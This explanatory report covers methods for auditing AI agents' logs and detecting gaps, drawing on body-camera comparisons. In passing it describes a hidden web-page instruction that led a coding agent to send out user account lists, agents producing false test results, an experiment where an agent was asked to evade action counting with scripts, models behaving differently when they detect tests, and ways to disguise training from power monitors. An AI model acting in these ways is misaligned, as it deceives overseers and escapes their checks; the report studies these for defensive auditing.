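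A live test by Theodoro shows how much the choice of records matters. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and Theodoro shut down the relays that carried their logs, so a log of requests sent and a log of requests received lost entries at the same time. On average, 6.8 per cent of the actions in a run appeared in no record. The 95 per cent interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the data and the messages sent, raised this to 269. The final state also lacked changes that later actions had overwritten, but the outages did not cause those gaps.

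Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, mostly from when the laptop running the test had slept or was on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97 to 90 per cent. Even so, the test suggests that an auditor should look for a second record that fails for different reasons from the first. Two logs that pass through the same relay are a poor choice, even if different programs write them.

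### Testing the comparison

Matching errors can distort both leftover counts. If the same 30 emails appeared in both the 100 and the 40 under different identifiers, the true counts would be 70 and 10, and the estimate of emails missing from both records would fall from 2.1 to 0.4.

Hou and colleagues matched requests by time, model name and token count (tokens are the chunks of text that models process), but they have not measured how often this goes wrong. It could go wrong when the two records name different models. In one of their trials, the gateway sent all 60 requests to a model called MiniMax-M2.7, but the agent's log named claude-sonnet-4-6, the model the agent was set up to use. A rule that required the two names to be the same would have matched none of the 60.

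An auditor can test the comparison much as Dai and colleagues did, by deleting known entries from a copy of the log and comparing the log with a record that shouldn't match it, such as the gateway's record for a different month.

Full matching is not always practical, for instance if someone has to read each email to decide which log entry it belongs to. The auditor can then draw gateway actions at random and look for them in the log. If a sample of 300 actions is all there, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the share missing from the log is below about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent were missing, a random sample of 300 would have only a 4.9 per cent chance of including none of them (0.99 to the power of 300). If one of the 300 is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

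A sample of 300 can easily miss a gap that affects only a rare type of action. Suppose an agent makes one payment for every 200 emails, and the harness logs every email but no payments. A random sample of 300 actions would include no payments about 22 per cent of the time, and the log would appear complete. Rare but important actions need their own sample, or full matching. The rule also applies only to actions that reached the gateway.

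### Signs that logging has stopped

The nearest equivalent of a camera's power data is a heartbeat, a short message that the logging software sends at fixed intervals. If the heartbeats stop while the agent is still calling its model, someone can investigate within minutes. But a heartbeat shows only that the logger is running, so it would not reveal a tool that has no code to log its actions, just as power data cannot reveal a camera that stayed in standby.

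Sequence numbers can reveal individual lost entries. In *HANSARD*, an alarm sounds as soon as an entry arrives after a gap in the numbering, so this alarm cannot detect the loss of a session's final entries. Including the latest sequence number in each heartbeat would help detect those losses.

In Theodoro's simulations, numbering failed when entries disappeared in blocks or when actions bypassed the gateway. In the live test, an estimate based on gaps in the numbers was typically off by 14 actions out of roughly 330, while the estimate that used the final state was typically off by 4.

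An alert on falling log volume works without numbered entries, but each type of event should have its own alert, like those OpenAI added after its three-month gap. If a system normally writes 10,000 entries a day and 50 of them record new API keys, losing all 50 lowers the total by only 0.5%, but the count for that type falls to zero. Volume alerts will usually miss a small loss within one type. They also miss events the software has never logged, because there is no normal volume to compare with.

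### Records that other parties keep

When one officer's camera is off, a colleague's camera may have filmed the same job. Similarly, the services an agent uses may keep their own records. A recipient's mail server records the emails that arrive, and a bank records payments. Recipients' records could have revealed the 300 webmail messages in the example, if the auditor had known whom to ask.

The model provider may also have copies of the agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues found these copies accurate when they checked them, but the copies contain only the model's instructions to the harness, not a record of what the harness then did.

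A provider's bill is weaker evidence, but customers already have it. If the bill lists 5,200 calls and the log has 5,000, someone should look for the other 200. However, the provider earns more when the total is higher. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that services can charge for reasoning text and internal calls that customers never see, and could inflate either. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a way for customers to detect inflated token counts from a service's responses. Seven of the 15 commercial services tested behaved consistently with inflation. This doesn't prove overcharging, but a bill larger than the log would suggest could be due to inflation rather than missing entries.

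A correct total can also hide errors, as it did with the numbers of videos and jobs in Victoria. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, point out that a broker between the customer and the provider can charge twice for one genuine call and leave out another. In their system, TokenProv, the broker and the provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call, and an auditor matches these records to the charges one to one. Anyone who kept a signed record can send it directly to the auditor, which would expose a call that the broker left off the bill.

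In tests, TokenProv's auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that used validly signed records. The system needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, not counting the model's own work. But the audit covers only the records it receives, so a bill may still pass the audit if everyone with a record of a call withholds it. TokenProv also covers only model calls, so it would not show whether the agent sent an email.

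### Recording where the agent must pass

Automatic triggers on police cameras start recording only when certain events occur. With software, a firm can go further and block every route that it does not record. *HANSARD* proposes recording at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation.

Before the agents start work, the firm would also publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. An investigator could then tell a record the firm had lost from one it never promised to keep. The *HANSARD* design still needs testing.

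A program must also go through the operating system to open a file or start another program. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that observes an agent at this point. The software records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens, the network connections it makes, and its messages to and from the model. It then links each message to the actions that followed, using their timing, shared details such as file names, and which program started which.

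In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, and a second model identified the attack from that record. In two other tests, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that were delaying one another. It slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9 per cent over three tasks. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether AgentSight could find entries missing from an agent's log. Dai and colleagues provide better evidence for that use, because they used a similar record of processes to expose false test results.

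Software like AgentSight can show what a script did when the harness logged it as one command. It could show the script connecting to a mail server, though perhaps not how many emails it sent over that connection. The software may lose track of the activity if an agent writes a file that an unrelated program uses an hour later. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a way to follow activity through files into later programs. Neither approach covers actions on computers where the firm has not installed the monitoring software.

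A gateway log alone may leave out a great deal. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems investigate computer break-ins, calculated what share of the actions under investigation different records could support. The full set of records supported 97.3 per cent, records from individual computers 85.3 per cent, and network records only 37.3 per cent. The test did not involve agents' own logs, so these percentages will not carry over exactly, but they are a good reason to combine a gateway log with records from the computer itself.

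### Planted actions

Some police officers film a short test video at the start of each shift, although the City of Minneapolis' *Minneapolis Police Department Mobile and Body Worn Video Recording Equipment Programs Audit* (2017) found that officers did not run their start-up checks consistently. An auditor can test an agent's log much more thoroughly, for example by having the agent use every tool it has, including sending 300 emails to test addresses, and then looking for each action in the log. Outside researchers found the gaps in Microsoft's Copilot logs in much the same way.

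Planted actions can reveal missing fields, incorrect settings and tools that have no logging code. They do not require a second record, because the auditor already knows what the agent did. They are less useful for intermittent faults, such as the one in Copilot Studio, so it makes sense to repeat them after software updates and at busy times. If all 300 test emails appear in the log, the rule for random samples gives the same 1 per cent limit, but that limit applies only to that type of action under those conditions.

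Planted violations can also test the auditors. Zhao has proposed, but not yet run, a test that would create known violations with a complete reference record, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent record before the auditors see the evidence. It would measure how often they reach the right verdict, including "undecidable", and how often they wrongly report a violation.

### Measuring computing power

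Some hidden activity is large enough to detect from the computing power it uses. The main example is a company secretly training a large model in breach of an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an inspector checks that a company's declared activities explain nearly all the computing its chips did. If they do, the unexplained remainder is too small for a large secret training run.

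The totals may differ even if the company is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might declare 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would leave a third of the work unexplained.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that needs only an electricity meter outside the operator's control. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

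The most effective disguise was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of measurements still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

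These methods are of little use for checking an ordinary agent log. Agents run models that have already been trained, and running a model does not produce the regular cycle that training does. Sending one unlogged email also uses far too little electricity to notice. Compute accounting might reveal that a company ran many more agents than it declared, but it wouldn't show what those agents did.

### Where agents differ from officers

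Agents are easier to audit than officers in some ways. A firm can force an agent's actions through a recorded channel and match all of them, but a police department cannot control every way an officer meets the public. Several other differences make agents harder to audit.

A dispatch record names the officers who attended, but an agent may share an account with a person, as in Zhao's example. Giving every agent its own account would help auditors tell the two apart.

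An officer works a fixed shift and can be in only one place at a time. An agent may run in fifty sessions at once, or in none, so its records have no fixed amount of time to cover. The auditor instead needs a complete list of the routes through which the agent can act, and that list can become outdated whenever someone installs a new tool or issues a new key.

Complaints are also less likely to expose a gap in an agent's logs than to expose missing police footage. A driver stopped by police knows about the stop and can report it, but if an agent copies a customer database, the customers may never find out.

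An officer normally has no control over the dispatch system, but a firm may control every record of its agent's actions. If it does, according to *HANSARD*, only a conflict with other organisations' records can expose a dishonest record-keeper. A customer in a dispute with the firm may therefore find a recipient's records more useful than the firm's gateway log, even if the recipient's records cover fewer actions.

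### Would recording deter an agent?

Recording may deter some officers from misconduct, though the ten camera trials suggest that this depends partly on who controls the camera. There is little evidence on whether recording deters AI agents. A model could respond to recording only if its prompt, tools or training gave some indication that it might be recorded.

By 2026, safety researchers saw models' ability to recognise tests as a major obstacle to evaluation, because a model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Recording could plausibly affect a model's behaviour too. But in everyday use, a model might have evidence both that a log exists and that nobody reads it.

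One of Theodoro's experiments comes close to testing this. An agent's prompt described how an auditor would count its actions and included a request to keep the count low. The agent had a tool that could run many actions from one script, which the logs recorded as a single call. In 11 of 23 sessions, the agent used no scripts, so it often passed up an easy way to keep the count low. Under a neutral prompt, it used no scripts in only one session. The agent did not find any other way around the logs in any session.

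The agent may have behaved this way because it was reluctant to hide its actions, or because the prompt did not mention scripts and it did not realise they would help. Theodoro considers the agent a weak adversary. The prompt both told the agent about the count and asked it to evade the count, so the experiment cannot show what the information alone would have done.

A better test would follow the design of the camera trials. Researchers could tell a random half of the agents that an outside system was recording them, secretly record all of them in full, and compare the two groups. They should measure total activity as well as violations, since police in Rio registered far fewer incidents when they wore cameras. Agents, too, might do less, or they might move their activity to channels they thought were unrecorded.

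Auditors can use planted actions to find missing log entries even if the model suspects a test, because the harness normally logs tool calls the same way regardless. Planted actions are weaker evidence of how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test.

### The cost of a second record

A second record may duplicate everything the agent handled, including private letters, source code and passwords. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends selective logging and limits on access to protect sensitive data. For an audit, leaving out fields is much better than leaving out events, because an auditor can often do without the text of an email but needs to know that the agent sent it.

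Zhao proposes that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the claim is true, with limits on access and retention. For the claim that a person approved every email with an attachment, the gateway could keep the time, sending program, recipient, attachment hash and transaction identifier, but would not need the email's text or the attachment itself.

Hashing can also protect identities. The software that gathered the logs for *TokTier* exported only counts, and it hashed the identifiers with keys that never left each user's machine. But an auditor could not match those identifiers with a gateway's record unless the gateway used the same keys.

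*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that encrypts each event's content with a separate key, so a firm could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, could read every event in it. The system adds 512 bytes per event, or about half a gigabyte for a million events, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

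Records of coding agents also reveal a lot about the people who use them. Hou and colleagues warn that managers could rank developers by their number of retries or the cost of their sessions. They propose banning this, limiting how long firms keep raw logs, setting a minimum group size for reported figures, and collecting data only from developers who opt in. Opt-in collection is reasonable for productivity research, but it would undermine an audit because the record would leave out everyone who declined.

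Shorter retention protects privacy but leaves less evidence. In *APTInvestBench*, limiting retention reduced the share of actions that the records could support from 97.3 to 65.3 per cent. Both records also need the same retention period, or entries that have expired from one will look like omissions when an auditor compares them. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act. The tool checks for retention periods below the six-month minimum and flags systems that log only a sample of events.

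As a compromise, *HANSARD* suggests separate retention periods for the entries' contents and their fingerprints. If a firm kept the fingerprints longer, an auditor who arrived after the contents had expired could still count the entries and check whether someone else's copy was genuine.
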